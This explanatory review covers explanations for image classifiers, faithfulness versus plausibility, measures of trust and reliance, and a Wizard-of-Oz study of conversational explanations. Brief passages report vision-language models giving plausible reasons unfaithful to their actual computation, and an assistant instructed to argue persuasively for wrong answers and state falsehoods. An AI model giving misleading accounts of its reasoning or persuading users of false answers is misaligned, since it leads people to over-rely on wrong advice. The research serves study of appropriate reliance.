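# Dialogue, Trust and Reliance on Image Classification Systems

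## Image classifiers, their explanations, and what it means to rely on them

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories. Even an accurate classifier makes mistakes, so its user, such as a doctor with a scan or a birdwatcher with a photo, has to decide each time whether to accept its answer. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make such models understandable to people, hope that explanations will help with that decision. An explanation can be a picture, a written reason or a conversation. Language models have made conversation easy to offer, but it is an open question whether it helps people judge a classifier better or just makes them more likely to believe it.

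### From photograph to label

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), an experiment on conversations about image classifiers, uses the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "Siamese cat". The classifier, usually a deep neural network, receives the photograph as a grid of numbers for the colour of each pixel. It passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to compute a score for every category it covers. It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the category with the highest probability becomes the label.

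A classifier's top label can have quite a low probability. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a picture containing an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. Accuracy also varies a great deal between classifiers. The three that Zhang and colleagues used gave the correct top label for 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

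The user can't learn from these numbers why the network labelled the cat a Siamese. A training procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its labels matched those on the training pictures, so there is no programmer's rule about blue eyes or dark ears to look up. A single number inside the network seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) attribute the difficulty to this lack of intuitive parts and note that some networks already had more than 200 layers. The output looks the same whether the network labelled the cat correctly because of its face or because it was on a sofa, where the Siamese cats in the training pictures tended to sit.

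### Heatmaps

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, marks the image regions that counted most towards a prediction. The experiments on dialogue repeatedly use two methods of making heatmaps.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, uses the internal values of a convolutional network. The layers of such a network produce grids ("activation maps") that record how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place. For each map in the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM calculates how much the "Siamese cat" score would change if the map's values changed slightly (the gradient), and averages the results into one weight. The heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the k-th map, αₖ is its weight, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero so that only evidence for the category remains.

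LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the classifier's internals. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's probability for "Siamese cat" based on which patches remain, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Finally, it highlights the patches with the largest positive weights in the linear model.

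Two other common methods are Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), adds up gradients along a straight path from a black image to the photograph. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), assigns each feature its average effect on the prediction over all the possible orders of adding the features.

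A heatmap can reveal that a classifier relies on an irrelevant cue. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to label snow as "wolf". They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any explanation, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the image patches highlighted by LIME, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because every student saw a bad classifier, the experiment does not show whether heatmaps help people separate good classifiers from bad ones or make them warier of all classifiers.

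Heatmaps also do not show which features within a region mattered. A user who sees a bright patch over the cat's face still has to guess whether the classifier relied on the colour of the fur, the shape of the ears or the blue of the eyes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of LIME: if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole image.

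### Text explanations and conversations

A text explanation is a written reason for a prediction, given without dialogue, such as "pale body, dark ears and face, blue eyes". It names properties that a heatmap can only highlight. Both are static explanations, which the user gets once and cannot question. In a conversational explanation, the user can ask follow-up questions, such as what the red area means, whether the sofa mattered, or why the label was not "Burmese". A conversation can include heatmaps and written reasons, so the main difference is that the user helps decide what comes next. Conversations also usually provide more information, so when people do better after one, it is hard to tell whether asking questions helped or just the extra information.

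Engineers can build the conversation in two ways. One is a separate agent that talks about a classifier. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) outlines such a system, in which one module interprets the user's question and picks an explanation method, another runs that method on the classifier, and a third writes the reply. An answer about the cat would then rest on a calculation such as LIME's and have the same faults. Lakkaraju and colleagues warn that small changes to an input can alter an explanation considerably, and that running the same method twice can give different results. If a language model writes the reply, it can add further errors.

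The other way, now common, is to use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The user uploads the photograph, gets "Siamese cat", asks why, and gets a reason from the same model. The user can directly question the model that made the decision, but no separate method has examined the computation behind the label, so in that respect the explanation is less direct.

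### Faithfulness and plausibility

The trouble with such reasons is that they can be plausible without being faithful, a distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. "Dark ears and blue eyes" is plausible for nearly any photograph of a Siamese cat, even if the model chose the label because of the sofa. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people will act on it, as when a judge consults a prediction about reoffending.

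A vision-language model generates its reason as it generates any other text, one piece at a time, from the image, the question and the answer it has already given. Its training favours text that resembles good explanations. Nothing in this process ensures that the reason matches the computation that produced the label, though it may happen to. *CAuSE* (2025) describes an attempt to link the two by starting the text generator from the classifier's internal state. This should make the explanation better informed, but it does not prove that the explanation is faithful.

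Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, devised a way to check whether the reason a model gives is what caused its answer. Their procedure collects the model's answer and reason, identifies the visual features that the reason cites, and uses an image generator to edit them. If the model cites a cat's blue eyes, the procedure changes the eyes and looks for matching changes in the answer and the explanation. They tested several models on 120 questions about images and found substantial gaps between the reasons the models gave and the causes of their answers. The test is imperfect because an edit can disturb more than the feature it targets, and a language model helps to score the changes. Researchers have not agreed on an alternative. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied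 Explanations* (2026), existing tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, so measuring faithfulness remains an open problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this problem also applies to heatmaps.

Testing whether users make better decisions with an explanation can measure whether the explanation is useful, but not whether it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented case, in which a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept answers that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

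### Following and rejecting advice

When someone must decide what a photograph shows and a classifier labels it "Siamese cat", the label is advice. The advice is right or wrong, and the person follows or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The classifier is right | The classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

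Reliance is acting on the system's advice. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also uses the terms this way. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) quotes a definition that also requires that the person would have chosen better alone. Under this definition, someone who would have called a Siamese cat a Burmese does not over-rely by accepting "Birman" instead, because both answers are wrong. Some measures of reliance record the person's answer before any advice, partly to distinguish such cases.

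An explanation can change how often people follow right advice without changing how often they correct wrong advice, so it matters to keep the two rates separate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Appropriate reliance rose overall, even though the explanations had not made people better at spotting errors.

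Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. On their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is therefore distinct from reliance, which is a behaviour. A user may trust a classifier but not consult it because she is in a hurry, or distrust it but accept its label because checking takes too long. Questionnaires and decisions can even give opposite results. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which measures that made people think harder reduced over-reliance, but the same people rated those measures worse.

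Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's real capabilities. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. In their examples, overtrust led the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* to leave a faulty navigation system unchallenged for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, and distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automatic controllers that could have helped them.

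Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose a user correctly expects the best of Zhang and colleagues' classifiers to be right about 84 times in 100. If she accepts every label, she still over-relies on the classifier for the roughly 16 photographs in 100 that it gets wrong. To do better, she needs some sign of which labels to doubt, which an explanation could in principle provide.

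### Two expectations about dialogue

One expectation is that dialogue fills gaps in the user's knowledge and so earns warranted trust. Its theoretical basis is Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they want one or two relevant causes, not the full list. Miller draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who describes explaining as a conversation in which the explainer finds and fills the gap in the other person's knowledge. A heatmap for "Siamese cat" is the same for a vet who wonders why the label was not "Burmese" and for a student who does not know what the colours mean, but a conversation can answer each one's question. Lakkaraju and colleagues, who interviewed doctors and policy researchers about the explanations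 they wanted, argue that interactive explanations should raise trust when the exchange shows that the model is right for the right reasons, and lower it otherwise. A user who asks about the sofa and learns that it strongly influenced the label should therefore trust the model less.

That argument depends on the answers being faithful. If they are only plausible, the user fills a gap in their understanding with something false. Miller himself observes that simple explanations may increase trust more than more probable ones, so a designer who wants users to trust the system has a reason to prefer simple explanations.

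The rival expectation is that fluent dialogue persuades users whether or not the system is right. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) cites several experiments in which plausible-sounding explanations led people to over-rely on wrong predictions. Conversation could make this over-reliance worse, because a language model can answer each doubt with another well-phrased reason. According to research reviewed in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, users tend to mistake fluency and length for accuracy. Long answers also take more effort to check.

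The most direct recent evidence for this view is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and answered again. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants could not tell from the conversations alone which assistant to believe. The figures were then 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no evidence that a good record made an assistant more persuasive.

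The questions were not about images, however, and the researchers had told the assistant to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to state falsehoods. An assistant that tries to explain a classifier honestly might do less harm. Jones and colleagues also found conversation much more persuasive than a static hint, but the hint gave only an answer and no reason, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of giving any argument.

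Under both expectations, people who talk to a classifier that is usually right will report more trust in it afterwards and follow its good advice more often. The expectations differ for photographs that the classifier gets wrong. People who have talked to the system should reject more of those labels if dialogue closes gaps in knowledge, but accept more of them if it mainly persuades. Neither a trust questionnaire nor an experiment in which the classifier is always right can distinguish between the two.

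## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers can ask people what they think of a system, test what they understand about it, or record the decisions they make with it. Each method can miss a change that another detects.

### Trust questionnaires

In a trust questionnaire, people answer questions or rate statements on a numbered scale, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and the researchers average the ratings into a score. Depending on the questions, the score can measure trust in the AI or trust in the method used to explain its decisions. In their 2023 experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked only about the explanation method (LIME or Grad-CAM), not the classifier. Their four questions covered competence, dependability, faith in future performance, and overall trust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked about the AI itself, with statements such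 as "I think I can trust the AI." He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) also asked about the AI in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, an experiment on loan decisions. They used the parts of a standard questionnaire, Trust in Automation, that cover how reliable and competent the system seems, how predictable and understandable it is, and general trust.

Trust in an explanation method and trust in a classifier can move in opposite directions. A user who learns from a heatmap that the classifier labelled the sofa instead of the cat may come to trust heatmaps more and the classifier less. The scores that Zhang and colleagues collected could therefore rise whether trust in the classifier rose, fell or stayed the same.

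Questions about the AI itself still measure an attitude, and attitudes predict behaviour only loosely. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, people's trust in the system had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow its advice. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who trusted the system less tended to look more at the underlying evidence (a correlation of −0.29). One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

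Behaviour can also change when trust does not. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. The explanations made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with explanations and 4.45 without. Participants rated their trust only once, after all the reviews, so the ratings cannot show whether they believed the right advice more than the wrong advice, which is what matters for appropriate reliance.

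### Willingness to use a system

To measure whether people would use a system, researchers usually borrow from the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of why people take up information systems. The relevant parts are perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use, and behavioural intention, which is a person's stated plan to use the system and the usual measure of willingness.

Zhang and colleagues asked three questions about usefulness, three about ease of use and two about intention. The intention questions were whether people would prefer to get explanations when available and whether they would recommend the explanations to others. Like the trust questions, these were about the explanations, so someone could give the top rating to both and still refuse to use the classifier.

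People also risk nothing by stating an intention. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) included a three-item scale of intent to use AI assistants. It reports that people preferred the AI's advice, but that neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour when incentives were at stake.

### Tests of understanding

People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor guide to what they can do. In Zhang and colleagues' model-selection task, participants saw five images that three classifiers had labelled identically. Only the explanations differed, and participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. Before any conversation, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps chose correctly about 82% of the time. People who saw LIME's highlighted patches chose correctly about 38% of the time, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing.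 Yet both groups rated their own understanding at a little over 4 out of 7.

*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for not comparing how accurately people label images with and without explanations, which would be the more obvious test. People can easily label everyday photographs without help, and when they can't, a highlighted region is unlikely to tell them the answer. Like the 2023 experiment, this one used images chosen so that the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations, which highlighted several distinctive features of the animal or object and avoided the background. The task therefore tests whether people can read an explanation that contains useful information, but not how often explanations contain it.

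Engineers sometimes have to choose between models, but a birdwatcher with one app never does. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* against relying on stand-in tasks like this one or on people's own ratings.

He and colleagues tested understanding by asking participants to name the three features of a loan applicant that had most influenced their own decision, then comparing these with the features that SHAP ranked highest for the AI. A high score means that the participant weighed the same features as the AI, which could come from understanding the AI or from being persuaded by it. A participant who realised that the AI gave too much weight to one feature, and so ignored that feature, would get a lower score.

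### Decisions before and after advice

Measuring reliance requires a record of people's decisions. In the most common procedure, which comes from research on how people use human advisers, a person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and any explanation, and then answers again. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who agrees with the AI followed it or had already reached the same answer.

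Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may stick to a first answer because they have committed to it, and that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's. Such experiments may therefore understate how much people would follow the same system in ordinary use.

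Two simple measures describe how much people follow the AI, whether or not it is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives them as follows:

- Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers
- Switch fraction = answers the person switched to match the AI's ÷ cases where the two disagreed at first

Schemmer and colleagues introduced two further measures that take account of who was right:

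- RAIR = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right
- RSR = cases where the person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always followed the AI when it was right and their own judgment when that was right would score 1 on each. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because there is no way to tell which judgment the person relied on. They also leave out cases where both were wrong. If the person then reaches the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues regard it as collaboration rather than reliance. With more than two categories, the person and the AI can choose different wrong labels, and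 a switch from the person's label to the AI's then counts towards the switch fraction but not towards RAIR or RSR.

In the hotel-review experiment, RAIR was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9% without explanations to 69.5% with them, a difference well within chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because simply following it more often would have lowered RSR significantly. This conclusion is a little strong, since RSR did fall slightly and the experiment could have missed a modest drop.

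Other explanations have moved the two measures in clearly opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that list important features with explanations that include examples. Examples made people better at accepting help, raising RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9% relative to features alone. They also made people worse at resisting bad advice, lowering RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% relative to no explanation.

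### A worked example

Suppose a person labels 100 images alone and then sees the AI's labels. Both are right on 45 images, only the person is right on 15, only the AI is right on 25, and neither is right on the last 15. Alone, the person scores 60 and the AI 70. Assume the 45 stay right and the last 15 stay wrong. Assume also that the person and the AI gave the same wrong label on those last 15, which keeps the agreement and switch fractions simple.

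When the person first sees the AI's labels, they adopt its answer in 10 of the 25 cases where only the AI is right, and keep their own in 9 of the 15 where only they are right. After a conversation about the classifier, they reconsider the same images and adopt the AI's answer in 20 of the 25 cases, but keep their own in only 3 of the 15. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical alternative, in which the person has a different conversation and then adopts the AI's answer in 12 of the 25 cases and keeps their own in 11 of the 15.

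| | Before | After the conversation | After a different conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Switch fraction | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| RAIR | 0.40 (10 of 25) | 0.80 (20 of 25) | 0.48 (12 of 25) |
| RSR | 0.60 (9 of 15) | 0.20 (3 of 15) | 0.73 (11 of 15) |
| Accuracy | 64 | 68 | 68 |

After the first conversation, accuracy rises from 64 (45 + 10 + 9) to 68 (45 + 20 + 3). The person corrects ten more of their own mistakes but gives up six more right answers, so over-reliance is worse. They are also no better at telling good advice from bad. Before the conversation they switched 40% of the time, whether the AI was right or wrong, and afterwards they switched 80% of the time. Accuracy improved only because the AI was right more often than the person when they disagreed.

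If the person switches in the same share *s* of cases whether the AI is right or wrong, accuracy is 45 + 25*s* + 15(1 − *s*), or 60 + 10*s*. It rises as the person follows more advice, up to 70, the AI's own score. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right more than half the time. A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong can expect to be more accurate by following more of it, but not more accurate than the AI alone.

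The other conversation produces the same accuracy, but the person switches to the system's answer no more often than before. They switch more when the system is right and less when it is wrong, so both RAIR and RSR improve. The two conversations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy, and the better one would appear to have no effect if the study reported only agreement.

### Comparing the pair with the AI alone

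At 68, the pair in the example still does worse than the AI would alone. The pair could score at most 85, by adopting all 25 of the AI's right answers and keeping all 15 of the person's. Schemmer and colleagues give a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, which requires the person and AI together to outperform either one alone. Their participants did not meet it, since their accuracy with advice was not significantly different from their accuracy without it. Participants in the study by He and colleagues also fell short, averaging 64.5% on loan decisions with an AI that was right 70% of the time.

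A pair can pass this test even when the person over-relies on the AI. If the person in the example adopted all 25 of the AI's right answers and kept only one of their own 15 right answers, the pair would score 71 and beat the AI. The person would still have accepted wrong advice in the other 14 cases, where their own answer was right. Where a mistake can do serious harm, as with a missed tumour on a scan, those 14 cases may matter more than the overall score.

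### Why some of the advice must be wrong

If the AI is right on every image in an experiment, nobody can over-rely on it, so RSR has no cases to count. A participant who accepts every label without looking gets the same perfect score as one who checks each label carefully. A conversation that made people more gullible would therefore appear to have improved their decisions. The model-selection task also doesn't show whether participants would catch a wrong label, because they choose between classifiers and never have to accept or reject a label.

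A few wrong labels from the classifier may not be enough to measure RSR either. With ten images and a classifier that is right 84% of the time, a participant would see one or two wrong labels on average. RSR counts only the wrong labels on images that the participant first classified correctly, so some participants might have no cases to count. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this by choosing the reviews so that their AI, which was 86% accurate overall, was wrong on half of the 16 each person saw. This measures RSR much better, but people may treat an AI that is wrong half the time differently from one that is seldom wrong.

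Even then, a finding of no difference can leave a wide range of effects possible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations did not significantly change how often people corrected wrong advice, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 31% reduction in the odds of correcting it to a 20% increase. The researchers also tested directly whether explanations had a different effect on how often people followed right advice than on how often they followed wrong advice, and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.387). Unlike the first result, this comparison addresses whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

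### How studies mix trust with reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They found that researchers often use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably, and confuse following the AI with following it appropriately. They do not say how many studies do this, and their sample could not have shown it. They included only experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and excluded those that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. The problem is probably worse in the excluded studies.

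Of the 22 studies, 16 measured accuracy, the most common measure. Thirteen measured over-reliance, ten measured relative AI reliance (RAIR), and nine measured relative self-reliance (RSR). Under-reliance, agreement fraction and switch fraction were each measured in eight studies. Twenty studies also collected people's own ratings, such as confidence or trust. Raees and Papangelis warn that a person may give a system high trust ratings simply because it agrees with them.

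The terms "trust" and "reliance" are confused in both directions. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, some researchers call reliance a "behavioral trust measure", although reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same correlation of 0.425 as *Show me the evidence*, but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust. A reader could easily mistake this for a correlation between two kinds of behaviour, but the questionnaire only records what people said about the system.

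Studies also differ in which cases they count as over-reliance. Ten of the 22 used the broad definition, which counts every final answer that follows wrong advice. In the worked example, the person follows 21 of the AI's 30 wrong labels before the conversation and 27 afterwards, so over-reliance rises from 70% to 90%. Another ten used the approach behind RAIR and RSR, which counts only the 15 cases where the person's first answer was right, so over-reliance rises from 40% to 80%. A formula in the review's appendix divides the same mistakes by all 40 initial disagreements, so the rise is from 15% to 30%. The remaining two studies used a scheme that counts switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one as "beneficial over-reliance", although most researchers would call it appropriate. Over-reliance figures from two experiments are comparable only if both counted the same cases.

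## Conversations with a human expert posing as an AI

Zhang, Yang and Li say they ran the first experiment on how free-form conversation affects people's understanding of a neural network's explanations. They first posted the work online in September 2023. An early version covered 60 people who discussed an explanation with an expert. The final version, published in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* in May 2025, adds 60 people who read about the explanation instead. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *User-Centered Dialogue Systems* (2024), describes the larger experiment in detail.

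The study was a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person operates a system that participants believe is autonomous. Participants typed questions into a chat window, and a specialist in explainable AI typed the replies. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure the benefit of conversation before anyone built a chatbot, and to collect conversations that a chatbot could later learn from. In 2025, they tested an automated explainer.

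Using a human also avoided a problem with real chatbots, which sometimes make things up. The experts were told to answer faithfully from what they knew, so the results suggest what a knowledgeable and honest explainer can achieve. A chatbot that makes mistakes might do worse.

### The procedure

The 120 participants responded to advertisements on an online forum or to emails sent around a university in Singapore. All were at least 21, spoke fluent English and had never worked on explainable AI. Zhang's thesis lists 55 from the humanities (including psychology and economics), 26 from science, 23 from business and 16 from engineering. Each received $10.

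Each participant worked with only one explanation method, LIME or Grad-CAM. They first answered five model-selection questions and 13 questions about their own views, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then spent time on a page about a single example and answered all the questions again.

Everyone saw the same left half of that page, which described the task, the classifier and the explanation method, and showed a photograph, the classifier's label for it, the LIME or Grad-CAM explanation, and a short text about that explanation. The photograph did not appear in the test questions. On the right, half of the participants saw the chat window. The rest saw a timer and could move on only after 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations.

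To keep their replies consistent, the experts built a collection of questions and answers, starting from their knowledge of the two methods and a pilot with six people. When a participant asked something new, they added their reply to the collection, and they consulted it when someone else asked the same question.

### Choosing a classifier from its explanations

In the model-selection task, each question showed one photograph three times, with the same label, such as "goldfish" or "Siberian husky", but a different explanation each time. The three labels came from three networks: Swin Transformer (84.1% accuracy on ImageNet), VGG-16 (71.6%) and AlexNet (56.5%). The order of the networks varied.

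Zhang and colleagues preferred explanations that highlight several distinctive features and little background, so they would rank one that highlights a fish's head and tail above one that highlights only the head. They reasoned that a network that uses several features can still get the answer right when one of them is hidden. This makes sense but isn't obvious, because a participant might reasonably think the best classifier focuses on the single most telling feature, and would then choose wrongly.

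Real explanations do not always follow this pattern. A weak network may happen to rely on the same features a person would, and three networks that give an easy photograph the same label may have equally sensible explanations. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test people's understanding rather than the explanations themselves, so they picked photographs that did fit the pattern.

The task participants saw also differed from the one the paper describes, which was to choose the network that would be most accurate on new images. On screen, participants read that the networks differed in accuracy, but their task was to choose the one that "best explains its prediction". Someone could do that without thinking about accuracy. A high score shows that the participant agreed with the researchers about which explanation was most sensible, and only indirectly that they could tell which network was most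 accurate.

### Results

The table gives the average for each group before and after the conversation or the reading, with the standard deviation in brackets. Accuracy is the share of the five model-selection questions that participants got right. The other measures run from 1 to 7.

| | Conversation: before | Conversation: after | Reading: before | Reading: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIME** | | | | |
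| Selection accuracy | 0.38 (0.20) | 0.53 (0.16) | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.40 (0.20) |
| Self-rated understanding | 4.03 (1.35) | 5.30 (0.88) | 4.57 (1.43) | 4.60 (1.16) |
| Perceived usefulness | 5.09 (1.07) | 5.92 (0.66) | 5.67 (0.95) | 5.33 (0.96) |
| Perceived ease of use | 4.48 (0.94) | 5.28 (0.84) | 4.87 (1.26) | 4.48 (1.26) |
| Behavioural intention | 5.25 (0.95) | 5.83 (0.81) | 5.73 (0.69) | 5.27 (1.08) |
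| Trust in the method | 4.15 (0.88) | 4.92 (0.73) | 4.37 (0.90) | 4.36 (1.05) |
| **Grad-CAM** | | | | |
| Selection accuracy | 0.82 (0.21) | 0.92 (0.11) | 0.81 (0.20) | 0.79 (0.19) |
| Self-rated understanding | 4.17 (0.91) | 5.43 (0.97) | 4.07 (1.34) | 4.40 (1.28) |
| Perceived usefulness | 5.49 (0.97) | 6.12 (0.60) | 5.58 (0.59) | 5.46 (0.69) |
| Perceived ease of use | 4.71 (0.95) | 5.58 (0.82) | 4.36 (1.15) | 4.70 (1.21) |
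| Behavioural intention | 5.52 (0.65) | 6.08 (0.79) | 5.45 (0.71) | 5.33 (0.83) |
| Trust in the method | 4.40 (1.00) | 5.19 (0.80) | 4.22 (0.96) | 4.42 (0.87) |

People became better at choosing the network after talking to the expert, but not after reading. With both LIME and Grad-CAM, accuracy rose by 0.12 more in the conversation group than in the reading group, or about 0.6 of a question out of five. The gain is modest but probably real. With about 30 people in each group, the final gap of 0.13 between the two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 for LIME and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. Practice can't explain the gain, since the reading group also answered the same five questions twice.

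These averages and standard deviations are a better guide than the significance tests in Zhang's thesis, because several of the printed p-values do not match the F statistics next to them. An F statistic compares an effect with the variation expected by chance, and the p-value is calculated from it. For the comparison of the two groups' gains in accuracy, the thesis gives F = 11.3 and p = .01, but that F corresponds to a p-value of about .001. For behavioural intention, it gives an F of 3.92 for two effects, with p = .005 for one and p < .001 for the other. An F of 3.92 corresponds to a p-value of about .05, so either the F or the p-values must be wrong. Some of the errors make the results look weaker than they are, and others make them look stronger.

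Among participants who had a conversation, trust in the explanation method rose by 0.77 points for LIME and 0.79 for Grad-CAM. Readers' trust did not change for LIME and rose by 0.20 points for Grad-CAM. The first group's final trust was 0.56 points higher than the readers' for LIME and 0.77 points higher for Grad-CAM, differences of between 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations.

Willingness to use explanations (behavioural intention) rose by a little under 0.6 after conversations. It fell among readers, by 0.46 for LIME and 0.12 for Grad-CAM. The readers also came to see the explanations as less useful. Zhang suggests that trying to work out the explanations alone frustrated them, and cites research in which people who were a poor fit with an AI system reported worse moods and then rated the system lower. They may also have been bored, because the page probably took only a few minutes to read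 and the timer kept them on it for 15.

The fall for LIME may also be partly due to chance. Before anyone had talked or read, the LIME readers already gave higher ratings than the LIME talkers on every question about their views, including behavioural intention (5.73 against 5.25). When the same people answer again, an unusually high average tends to fall and an unusually low one tends to rise. The talkers finished at 5.83 on intention, barely above where the readers had started. The Grad-CAM groups give better evidence that conversation made people more willing to use explanations, because they began much closer together on intention. The talkers rose from 5.52 to 6.08, while the readers fell from 5.45 to 5.33.

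The readers seem to have joined the study after the talkers. An early version of the paper has identical results for the 60 talkers but no reading group, and the researchers set the reading time to the average length of the conversations, which they could calculate only after the conversations had ended. Participants got LIME or Grad-CAM at random, but the thesis describes them only as "divided" between talking and reading, not randomly assigned. If the researchers recruited the readers separately, the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Their similar accuracy at the start (0.38 and 0.37 for LIME, 0.82 and 0.81 for Grad-CAM) is some reassurance.

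After a conversation, people rated their understanding of LIME (5.30) and Grad-CAM (5.43) almost the same, but they chose the right network 53% of the time with LIME and 92% with Grad-CAM. The LIME group may have had an illusion of explanatory depth, believing they understood the system better than they did. They may also have learned a good deal about how LIME works, which the five questions did not test. Either way, their greater confidence was a poor sign of how well they could use LIME to judge a classifier.

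### What people asked

The 60 conversations had 27.4 turns on average, and each turn had about 14 tokens (words or parts of words), so a typical conversation was about 400 tokens long, less than a page of text. Participants asked 397 questions in total, or between six and seven each on average, which Zhang and colleagues sorted into six categories.

| Category | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
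| Basic concepts of explanation methods | 95 | 24% | Whether LIME works without the internet |
| How explanation methods work | 91 | 23% | Why LIME did not highlight the whole leopard |
| Basic concepts in machine learning | 85 | 21% | What a deep learning model is |
| Uses, performance and limits of classifiers | 68 | 17% | How precise the classifier is |
| Other or new explanations | 42 | 11% | How the classifier would label a picture of both fish and people |
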